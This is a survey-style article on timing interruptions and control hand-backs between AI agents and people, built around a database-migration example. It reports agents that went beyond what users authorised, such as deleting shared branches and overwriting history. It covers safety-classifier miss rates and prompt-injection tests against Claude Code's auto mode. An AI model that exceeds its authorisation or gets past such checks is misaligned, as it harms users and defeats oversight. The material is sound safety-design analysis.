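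People were 56 percent more annoyed and 49 percent more frustrated when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best. They also rated the alerts at the worst moments as less respectful of their work. Timing had no detectable effect on how long they took to finish the task or return to it, although the software measured time only to the nearest second. In *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, Powers (2019) asked undergraduates to plan a trip and found that the position of an interruption within the task mattered, but the number of interruptions had no effect on performance.

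More recently, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five working days as they used an AI assistant that offered help with programming. The developers accepted 52 percent of offers to review their code just after a commit, when they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. They accepted 31 percent of offers of more help made just after they had rejected the assistant's edit, and dismissed 62 percent. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because people may welcome a review more than another suggestion from an assistant that has just failed.

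Task boundaries can also come too often to be useful. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 occasions when a programming assistant acted without being asked. Task boundaries were generally the best time for it to act, but responding whenever the programmer finished a block of code produced too many messages.

Breakpoints resemble transition-relevance places, where a speaker's turn could be complete. People can recognise both from the structure of the activity, in which small units sit inside larger ones. The end of a sentence in a story is a good place for "mm hm" but a poor place to change the subject. Similarly, a finished edit is a smaller boundary than a finished document.

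The important difference is that everyone in a conversation hears the same turn, whereas the agent usually can't observe the engineer's meeting. A transition-relevance place also gives the next person a recognised right to speak, but a breakpoint only makes an interruption less disruptive, and the person may still not want one. The agent can choose a safe boundary in its own work, such as the end of a batch, but it often has to let the engineer choose when to respond.

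McFarlane (2002) compared this arrangement with three others in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*. Each could be useful in the migration.

| Method | How it works | Possible use in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The person has to respond at once. | A running command is damaging live records. |
| Negotiated | The person learns that something is waiting and chooses when to respond. | The agent has a question about duplicates and other work to do meanwhile. |
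| Mediated | A go-between chooses the moment. | A program holds routine reports until the engineer's calendar is free. |
| Scheduled | Interruptions come at times arranged in advance. | The agent and the engineer agree at 14:00 to review the test at 15:00. |

McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they caught characters jumping from a building. Matching puzzles interrupted the game, which kept running while hidden. With the negotiated method, a brief flash announced each puzzle and the player decided when to open it. The mediated method delayed each puzzle until few characters were in the air, and the scheduled method showed the puzzles every 25 seconds.

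Players did best at the game with the negotiated method and preferred it to the immediate and scheduled ones. They solved the puzzles soonest with the immediate method, but made more mistakes on them. With the negotiated method, they sometimes left puzzles too long or never solved them. McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small delays matter a great deal.

The negotiated method is also the most like conversation. McFarlane cites the psychologist Herbert Clark's observation that people can accept an interruption, accept it on changed terms, decline it or withdraw. An engineer who replies "after my meeting" is accepting the interruption on changed terms. Because people may put off a question for too long, the agent should say when it needs the answer: "I can work on other things until 15:00, but then I'll need to know which address to keep."

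### When people stop reading the prompts

Well-timed checks are of little use if the person approves everything without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. In the middle of a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so people with their own data at stake might be more careful. Even so, the decline suggests that each extra prompt makes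 the next one less effective.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the checks. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.

One option is to stop only for risky or irreversible actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code uses a classifier to do this. Reading and searching files need no approval, nor do edits inside the project folder, because the person can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere, go to the classifier. A quick filter checks each action first, and a slower stage reasons about anything the filter flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route, so it may never ask the person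 anything.

The classifier judges both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's arguments can't influence it.

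Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With the quick filter alone, it wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the harmful ones. Adding the slower stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. That 17 percent is only about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 percent.

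In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An approval request should therefore state the exact action, the system it affects and how much the agent will change.

In the later experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those it allowed, so combining both reviews would have blocked just under 90 percent. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and people may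 choose different modes for different kinds of work.

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. An outside firm that Anthropic hired made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation of this result, and doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of running a project's tests. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach.

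In the migration, the agent needs only copied records until 15:05, so the company could withhold the password for the live database until the engineer approves the copy. A missed warning before then could not damage live data, even if the classifier works poorly.

The agent should ask the user to make one substantial decision rather than approve each of the 80 batches separately. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People clearly don't approve plans automatically, though the rejection rate may be higher because plans contain more to object to.

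### Predicting when people will step in

People differ in how closely they want to supervise an agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent could learn when a particular person is likely to step in. Twenty people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent that they could pause or override. Ten of the tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten. The resulting 400 runs make up a dataset called CowCorpus.

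People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent through difficult parts of a website, and to express preferences they had not mentioned. One example was toothpaste, where people often thought to specify a brand only after watching the agent choose another. The researchers sorted the participants into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and took many steps themselves, passing control back and forth with the agent.
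- Collaborative users stepped in selectively, often early, and nearly always returned control.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.

The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and with only 20 people, the boundaries between them are uncertain. Still, the groups suggest that an interruption can mean different things from different users. When a collaborative user takes over, the agent should expect to continue soon, but a takeover user may not need it again.

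Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the person would intervene. The paper reports that training raised the models' accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The better model rose from 23.9 to 85.3 percent. But people intervened at only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicted no intervention would also have been right 85.3 percent of the time.

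That program would never ask, so the researchers also used a timing score that rewards predicting the exact step and penalises earlier false alarms. The trained model scored 0.303 out of 1, compared with 0.151 for asking at every step and zero for never asking. Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model from 2025, scored 0.293 without special training. The trained model had learned something about when to ask, but it was still far from reliable.

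In a second study, 16 people used a web agent that asked for input only when the model predicted they would want to step in. Their ratings averaged 36.8 percent higher than those for the earlier agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, so the comparison was largely between different people. The new agent also asked less often, and the study did not include a version that asked equally rarely at random times. The higher ratings may be due more to fewer interruptions than to better timing.

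A more basic problem is that these models learn when people step in, which may not be when they should. A model trained on people who approve dangerous commands would predict that nobody will object to those commands. Guo and colleagues left the hands-off users out of the training because they had no interventions to predict. If the engineer is hands-off, the agent could reasonably send fewer progress reports, but it should keep the mandatory checks.

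## Handing control to a person who is absent or not ready

An agent can pick a good moment, word its question well and still get no answer. Or the person may answer at once but know too little about the work to take it over. The engineer in the migration could be in a meeting at 14:20 with the phone on silent, or at the desk at 15:30 with no idea what the agent has been doing for the past hour.

### Planning for no reply

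An agent that needs a decision can hand it to a person and wait, or decide alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, argue that both rules fail when other people depend on the outcome, because handing over the decision can leave them waiting forever, and deciding alone can lead to bad decisions. They propose a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan for who will hold the decision, for how long, and who gets it next. The plan can also include actions that allow more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting.

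A plan for transferring control can be written as a string of letters, where H is the human, A is the agent and D is an action that delays the deadline. In H(5)A, the agent decides if the human hasn't done so within five minutes. In H(5)DH(10)A, the agent waits five minutes, postpones the deadline and gives the human ten more minutes before deciding itself.

The best strategy is the one with the highest expected utility. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant over time, the formula for asking a human and taking the decision back at time T is:

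EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely the human is to reply at each moment, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, allowing for the chance and harm of a mistake. W(t) is the value lost by waiting until time t. After a delaying action, this loss grows as if from an earlier time, but the agent must also subtract the loss caused by the delaying action itself.

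Suppose the agent asks at 14:20 which email address to keep. The engineer takes an hour on average to answer by phone and is equally likely to reply in any minute. The engineer's decision is worth 100 points and the agent's guess 60. The agent has 40 minutes of other work, so waiting loses no points until 15:00 and 2 points a minute after that. At 15:00 it could also push the rest of the schedule back by half an hour, which would lose 5 points.

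| Strategy | What the agent does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | Guesses at once | 60.0 |
| H | Waits as long as it takes | 38.4 |
| H(40)A | Waits until 15:00, then guesses | 79.5 |
| H(40)DH(30)A | Waits until 15:00, moves the schedule back, waits until 15:30, then guesses | 85.0 |

The engineer has a 48.7 percent chance of replying by 15:00, so the third strategy is worth 0.487 × 100 + 0.513 × 60, or 79.5 points. Waiting indefinitely is worse than guessing at once, because an engineer who hasn't replied by 15:00 will take another hour on average, and each minute of that hour loses 2 points.

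A second delay could also be worthwhile. Each extra half-hour brings a 39 percent chance of a reply that is 40 points better than the agent's guess, so the agent should wait again if doing so causes no more than about 16 points of harm. If each postponement annoys people more than the last, the harm soon exceeds 16 points. Scerri and his co-authors prove that no single number of delays is best in every situation.

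They also conclude that if each minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply never changes, an agent that was right to start waiting is right to continue. It should set a time limit only if waiting will become more harmful or a reply less likely. A fixed limit, such as OpenClaw's default of 15 minutes, doesn't account for either change.

### What went wrong in Electric Elves

The idea came from failures in the researchers' office at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each person an agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. The first version learned from past choices which decisions the user wanted to make. Friday then handed those decisions over and waited for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the missing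 person was coming.

The team added a time limit, so that Friday decided for itself after five minutes without an answer. Scerri and colleagues describe four of the failures that followed:

- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too general a rule from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
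- One Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The time limit had ended the waiting by passing decisions to Friday, which made them badly. The 50 postponements happened for a different reason, which was that each was a small nuisance and the program never compared them with one longer delay.

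The second version calculated a strategy for each situation. People took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device, but about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, an agent that waited indefinitely scored −277, one that decided alone scored 14.8, and one that asked first and then decided scored 41.9. The best strategy changed when the user left the office or the meeting was larger.

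Ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the four mistakes, and its remaining errors were mostly minor, such as handing over a decision a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the users belonged to the research group that built the system and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. Friday also raised privacy concerns because it posted its user's location on a web page. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) returned to privacy and office social norms in *Electric Elves*, their retrospective on the project.

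Users could also override the calculation with fixed constraints. They could, for example, forbid Friday from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting if colleagues had already heard whether the user would attend. The migration needs a similar constraint at 15:05, requiring every permitted strategy to end with a person's approval or with the agent still stopped.

### Robots that ask for help

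Robots have to plan for absent people too, and some must rely on whoever is nearby. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, which escorted visitors and carried things around office buildings, had no arms. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes how the robots made up for such limits by asking people for help, for example to press a lift button. The designers knew about these limits in advance, and almost any passer-by could help. At 15:30 the migration agent also needs a person's help, but only the engineer has the phone with the login code.

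A harder problem is recognising when an instruction is unclear. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The paper's method, KnowNo, has a language model list possible actions and assign a confidence score to each. These scores may be badly wrong, so KnowNo first checks them against example situations with known answers.

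Suppose the designer wants the robot to succeed in 85 percent of tasks and has 400 examples. For each example, the program subtracts the model's confidence in the correct action from 1, so a high score means the model gave the correct action low confidence. The program then sorts the scores and takes the 341st lowest, because 85 percent of 401, rounded up, is 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot considers every action to which the model assigns at least 20 percent confidence. If the model assigns 60 percent to the plastic bowl and 30 percent to the metal one, both remain, so the robot asks which to use. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out.

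This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that the remaining actions include the correct one at least 85 percent of the time, averaged over sets of examples and new situations. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that one set of examples can be reused for many later tasks, and they extend the guarantee to plans with several steps. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than other methods.

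The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the examples and that the person always answers correctly. It also covers only the overall success rate, so a robot could meet the target while failing at one rare but dangerous kind of task. It doesn't specify what the robot should do if nobody replies.

Later work has looked for signals better suited to continuous movement. *INSIGHT* (2025) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It trained a second model to track how uncertainty changed over time and predict when the robot needed help. This second model was most reliable when trained on detailed labels, and the paper found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline.

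A robot may get stuck where the person can't help either. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to estimate how far it would get alone and how much a person's help would achieve. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot as it explored outdoors, and they also had to check the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules (for example, when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds), and one with alerts from the trained system.

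| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People had less to do and the robot explored more, but their trust in the robot did not change detectably. More than a third of the trained system's alerts still led to no useful help. Jiang and colleagues had also tested the system in simulation, where people responded at once. They caution that real users may delay or ignore an alert.

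When somebody does respond, the wording of the request may determine whether they can help. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) built an online game in which one person writes a robot's request and another tries to carry it out. Helpers who saw extra information, such as the names of robot parts or rooms, succeeded 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for those who got the same request without it.

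The writers knew that their readers might lack information, but often left it out anyway. In one task, helpers had to connect parts with invented names like "Vornak" and "Torvin". Helpers without labels did better when the request also gave a part's colour or shape. They also did worse than helpers with labels when language models wrote the requests, succeeding 57.5 percent of the time compared with 73.9 percent. Helpers couldn't ask questions in the game, which probably made the gap larger than it would be in conversation. But an engineer who reads a message between meetings may also have time for only one attempt.

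### Taking over a moving car

Drivers of partly automated cars are usually present when the car needs them, but their attention may be elsewhere. The car signals them to resume control with a take-over request. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. They were slower when they had been using a handheld device or looking at another task. They were faster in urgent situations, after an earlier take-over in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration.

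In conditions where drivers were slower on average, their times also varied more, so the slowest drivers were much further from the average. A designer who based a time limit on the average driver would give many drivers too little time.

Drivers also need time to regain full control after putting a hand on the wheel. In the driving simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Drivers watched the road more and steered more steadily when control came back at regular, predictable times than when the system switched off because they had looked away.

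Later research has also measured how well people drive after a take-over. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) combined 51 experiments. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing another task, particularly one that, like driving, used their eyes and hands. There was weak evidence that shorter warnings also made take-overs worse. Extra information during the take-over had no measurable benefit in the forms researchers had tried, perhaps because drivers had only a few seconds to use it.

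International rules therefore provide for a driver who does not respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. The car must keep checking that the driver is available. It warns the driver unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the warning lasts 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a take-over request. It must also do so if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

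During the demand, the car keeps driving and turns off any entertainment on its built-in screens. It must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows gently, turns on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. The manoeuvre normally begins no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started, but it can begin at once if there is a severe fault. After stopping, the car must not move off again until someone acts.

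When a car can foresee a handover, such as at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that it can still come to a complete stop before the exit if the driver never answers. An agent could similarly work out how long it needs to reach a safe stopping point, and ask early enough to get there if no one answers.

Regulation No. 157 dates from 2021, and the version described here took effect in January 2023. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2022) raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists these as a separate regulation, No. 185. No. 157 remains the closer comparison for a hand-back because it deals with cars whose drivers must take over again. It was still changing in May 2026,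 when the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers report critical incidents.

### Saying who has control

Two pilots who are both ready to fly can still be unsure which of them is flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* teaches a spoken exchange to prevent this. The pilot handing over says "You have the flight controls" and keeps flying until the other replies "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats "You have the flight controls" and looks to check that the other pilot has them.

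When one pilot offers control to another, the second pilot's reply confirms that they heard the offer and accept control. The first pilot then repeats the offer to confirm that they heard the acceptance. If the exchange stops after the offer, the first pilot is still flying the aircraft. An agent that sends "over to you" and then stops has completed only the first of these three steps.

For *Beyond the Black Box* (2004), Maurice Nevile filmed airline pilots on scheduled passenger flights and used conversation analysis to study how they manage this. The pilots fitted their words closely to the movement of hands, levers and displays, so each could tell what the other was doing and when it was complete. Their choice of "I", "you" or "we" also helped show who was responsible for a task. Much of this coordination depends on sitting side by side, which the agent and the engineer don't do.

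*A Context for Error* (Nevile and Walker, 2005) applied the method to an accident in April 1995, when a small jet flew into high ground near Alice Springs, Australia, after its crew set the wrong minimum altitude for the descent. On the cockpit recording, the pilots talked over each other, the co-pilot often stayed silent after the captain spoke, and the captain repeatedly corrected the co-pilot. Nevile and Walker concluded that this way of working together made it easier for the crew to make a mistake and harder to notice it.

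The loss of Air France flight 447 shows more directly what can happen when control is unclear. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting. According to the final report by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA (2012), ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft soon stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

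On this aircraft, the two pilots' control sticks do not move together. If both pilots use them, the computer adds their inputs, unless one pilot presses a button to take priority. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the second co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority. The first co-pilot took priority back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned to the cockpit seconds later. About two minutes after that, both co-pilots were moving their sticks, and the first said "go ahead you have the controls". The aircraft hit the sea less than a minute later, and everyone on board died.

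The stall had already begun before the silent exchange, so the exchange did not cause it, and the BEA's explanation of the accident centres on the crew's failure to recognise the stall. But the pilots lost a chance for one of them to fly while the other worked out what was wrong. The autopilot had also disconnected suddenly, at night, leaving control to pilots who did not understand why.

If an engineer starts correcting customer records by hand while an agent is still copying them, the database may end up with a mix of both their changes. A message claiming control is not enough to prevent this, so the harness should block the agent's writes from when the engineer starts working until the engineer hands the task back.

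### What a hand-back should contain

If a migration agent needs a code from an engineer's phone, it could send "Login required. Please advise." That message would arrive just as quickly as a fuller one, but the engineer would have to find out what has stopped and whether it matters. A useful hand-back message includes both.

| What the engineer needs to know | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
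| Where does the work stand? | "I've stopped and need a login code from you. The test is done, nothing is running, and I haven't changed the live database." |
| What is unfinished? | "I can't start the copy until I'm logged in to the old system. It has texted a six-digit code to your phone. Please type it into the login window that I've left open on your screen." |
| What is urgent? | "This code expires at 15:40, but I can request another. The copy itself will take about 80 minutes." |
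| What happens if nobody answers? | "I'll leave both databases as they are and remind you once, at 16:00." |

The second answer describes the code and where to type it because the helper may not recognise a name on its own, as in the game that Ekpo and colleagues built. The agent has already summoned the engineer, so this message can give full details without making the engineer answer twice. After typing the code, the engineer should say "done, carry on", and the agent should confirm that it is logged in and has resumed. Until then, neither should assume that the other is doing the work.

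Agents can most easily leave out the last answer, and it needs the most preparation. Suppose the old system logs the agent out at 16:05, in the middle of a batch. Stopping there would leave the batch half copied, so a safer default is to undo it and then pause. The agent must know before it starts that it can do this, and the engineer must have approved it in the original plan.

Pausing can do harm too. If customers can't place orders while the migration is stopped, an hour's wait may be worse than a mistake in a few records. The plan could then name a second person. The engineer would have ten minutes to answer, then an on-call colleague would have ten, and if neither answered, the agent would restore the old system. This is a transfer-of-control strategy involving two people and the agent.

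Cars and cockpits are less helpful as models for timing, because most agents can stop and explain the situation before a human takes over. A car at 130 km/h can't stop in the road to do this, and it covers about 360 metres in the 10 seconds before the fallback can normally begin. If the migration is paused safely between batches, the engineer can spend twenty minutes reading the log before deciding anything. An agent should therefore reserve alarms and short deadlines for the few cases in which something is getting worse by the minute, and otherwise use the extra time to give a fuller account.

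The car also has a driver strapped into the seat and sensors that check whether the driver's eyes are open. The agent can tell at most that the engineer is online, from a green dot beside their name. Before handing back something complicated, it could ask the engineer a question whose answer would show whether they have understood, such as which of two half-finished batches they want to restore first.

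Two pilots have similar training, look at the same instruments, and can each fly the aircraft, but the engineer can't copy 5,000 records a minute by hand. Taking control of the migration mostly means deciding what the agent should do next, so the engineer may need the agent's help even while in charge. A captain also has the rank to take the controls from a co-pilot by announcing it, but an agent that gets no answer from the engineer has no such right and can only carry out the fallback that somebody approved beforehand.

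## When the human interrupts

At 16:10 in the migration, the engineer remembers that closed accounts must not be copied and messages the agent. The agent has copied 150,000 records and is partway through another batch. When two people talk at once, one of them soon gives way. The agent has to give way too, but it must work out what the engineer wants, and going silent won't stop the copying.

### Talking at the same time

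People often talk at once without anyone minding. Schegloff, in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000), sets aside four kinds of overlap that the people involved don't treat as a problem:

- A listener starts just as the speaker is finishing, so the overlap ends by itself.
- A listener uses a continuer such as "mm hm".
- A speaker who can't think of a name lets someone else supply it, or a listener helps to finish a sentence.
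- Several people laugh, say goodbye or offer congratulations together.

In other overlaps, both people want the turn. They raise their voice or pitch, change pace, break off words, stretch sounds or repeat themselves. The timing suggests that speakers use even the changes that sound like stumbling to win the turn. In one recording, Bee is saying that she would go "into the city" while Ava finishes a sentence. Bee stretches the first sound of "city" until Ava reaches her last word, then repeats the clause with nobody talking over it.

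Schegloff follows these overlaps beat by beat, a beat being roughly a syllable. At each beat, a speaker can respond to what the other just did by dropping out, carrying on normally or competing harder. Many overlaps end after one beat because someone notices the other voice and stops. If one speaker gets louder instead, often on the second beat, the other usually stops within a beat. The great majority of overlaps end by the third beat.

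Overlaps last longer when both people have something to say that can't wait. In a family car, Anne says that she once owned about a hundred pairs of shoes. Her husband calls this a slight exaggeration, and she complains that he might as well call her a liar. He wants to joke that Anne is a centipede, which will only be funny if he says it soon. Their daughter wants to soothe Anne, which also can't wait. The husband and daughter keep talking over each other, and he gets louder until she stops mid-sentence.

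A speaker can also win the turn and still have no effect. At a dinner that Schegloff describes, Kathy is explaining her weaving when her husband talks over her. She lets him finish, then starts again with the same words, and the guest's next question is about what she said. Something similar happens if the agent answers the engineer's 16:10 message with "Understood" and goes on copying closed accounts.

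### The right to speak and the right to decide

Anyone can hear on a recording that two people are talking at once, but saying that one of them interrupted is usually a complaint that they had no right to start. Schegloff avoids the word in his analysis partly for this reason, and also because it causes serious problems as a technical term and people deal with overlap in much the same ways however it began.

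The practices he describes only require somebody to stop, so the father could have given way as easily as the daughter. Between the engineer and the agent, it is already settled that the agent gives way, because the engineer may step in at any time. The 16:10 message is therefore not an intrusion, even if it comes at an awkward moment.

The engineer also has authority over the migration regardless of whose turn it is to speak, so they don't have to wait for the agent to yield before using it. The agent should treat "stop the copy" as a decision already in effect, even if it was in the middle of a report.

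### Sorting the engineer's messages

Most messages that a human sends during a run don't require the agent to stop completely. An agent that halts for every message will get little done, but treating them all as comments will do damage.

| Message | Example | What the agent should do with the work | What it should reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Stop the copy." | Start nothing new, and finish or undo the current batch as agreed. | What has stopped and what has changed. |
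| Correction | "Closed accounts must stay behind." | Pause any work that would repeat the mistake, then change the plan. | Its new understanding, and how much finished work is wrong. |
| Addition | "Copy the delivery notes too." | Carry on if the current work is still valid. | Where the new work fits and when it will finish. |
| Question | "How many have you copied?" | Carry on. | The answer. |
| Acknowledgement | "OK, thanks." | Carry on. | Nothing, or a word in the next report. |

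At 16:10 the engineer sends a correction telling the agent to leave out closed accounts. The agent should stop writing to the new database and reply: "I've paused. I'll leave closed accounts out from now on. I've already copied about 12,000 of them. Shall I delete those from the new database?" It needs to ask about the deletion because nobody has approved one, but it can skip the remaining closed accounts without asking because the correction already covers them.

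An added instruction can widen the agent's authority, so it matters who sent it and what it covers. "Copy the delivery notes too" authorises the agent to copy one more kind of data, but not to change the notes or open other systems to find missing ones.

The wording of an interruption doesn't always reveal its type. An engineer who asks "Are you copying closed accounts too?" halfway through the copy may well be about to object. The agent should answer "Yes, and I've paused in case you don't want them." A needless pause between batches delays the migration by only a minute or two, while an agent that mistakes an objection for curiosity keeps copying 5,000 records a minute. When an agent can't tell whether a message is a stop, it should pause if pausing is safe.

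A harmless message can also end a run by accident, because any reply without a tool call returns control to the person. If the engineer writes "thanks" and the model replies only "You're welcome!", the migration may stop with 250,000 records still to copy. The model needs to send its reply together with the next tool call, or save it for the next report.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tested how well agents take in new information during a run. In each of 165 web tasks, such as shopping or managing a code project, the opening request left something out, contained a mistake or included an unwanted detail. A simulated user sent a correction once the agent had taken 60 percent of the number of actions it had needed in an earlier run.

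For additions, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, completed 55 percent of the tasks with the message and 13 percent without it. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23 percent with the message. Correcting a mistake made the most difference, because the models almost never succeeded without the correction. Removing an unwanted detail made less difference and mainly let agents finish sooner.

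Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, and the models took roughly as many actions overall as they did without it. That is encouraging for an engineer who remembers something late. But the tasks were hard, so some of the failures probably had nothing to do with the interruption. Zou and colleagues tested models from 2025 and sent them only useful information, never an order to stop.

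The harness can also misdeliver the human's message. Suppose the agent has asked which address to keep, and the engineer types "yes, the newer one" just as a request to write to the live database appears. If the harness takes "yes" as the answer to the request on screen, the engineer has approved the write without reading the request. Each answer therefore needs a link to the question that prompted it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) adds that each message should reach the model in exactly one request, even if it arrives just as the run is closing or the harness restarts. Otherwise the agent may miss a correction or apply it twice.

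### Voice agents that stop for the wrong sounds

Voice agents have only a fraction of a second to sort what they hear, so their mistakes are easy to observe. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers phoned voice agents from three companies with 278 tasks, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. In the realistic condition, callers had varied accents and background noise. They interrupted, said "mm-hmm", coughed and sometimes spoke to somebody else in the room.

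| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the caller and yields when interrupted | 100% | 69% | 83% |
| Ignores "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to others | 6% | 54% | 57% |
| Starts talking before the caller has finished | 14% | 21% | 84% |

An agent that stopped and replied whenever it heard anything would score 100 percent on the top row and zero on the middle one. OpenAI's agent came close to that. In one call, a customer said "Give me a moment" to another person while Google's agent was speaking, and the agent stopped and told the customer to take their time. Earlier in the call, the customer had interrupted with the answer to a question. The agent stopped talking but then said nothing for five seconds and didn't use the answer.

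With only these speaking habits added to clean audio, OpenAI's agent completed 57 percent of shop tasks, down from 71, and Google's completed 33 percent, down from 45. xAI's agent did slightly better, rising from 48 to 52 percent. Ray and colleagues tested models released between December 2025 and February 2026, so current ones may do better.

Many voice agents make these mistakes because they rely on silence to detect the end of a turn. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) explains that such a system stops talking when it detects speech, then treats the next pause as the end of a full turn. A listener who says "uh huh" to encourage the agent therefore cuts it off.

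The three researchers used conversation analysis to study how people cope. Their recordings, all in French, include 100 encounters between museum visitors and the robot Pepper in 2022, and 11 conversations with ChatGPT's voice mode in 2025. People learned that anything they said might trigger the agent, so they adapted how they talked. Some communicated with each other through gestures the agent couldn't detect. One newcomer began with ordinary conversational habits and gradually gave them up. The study examines only a few excerpts closely, so it can't show how common this is, but the same pattern appeared with both the old robot and the much newer voice agent.

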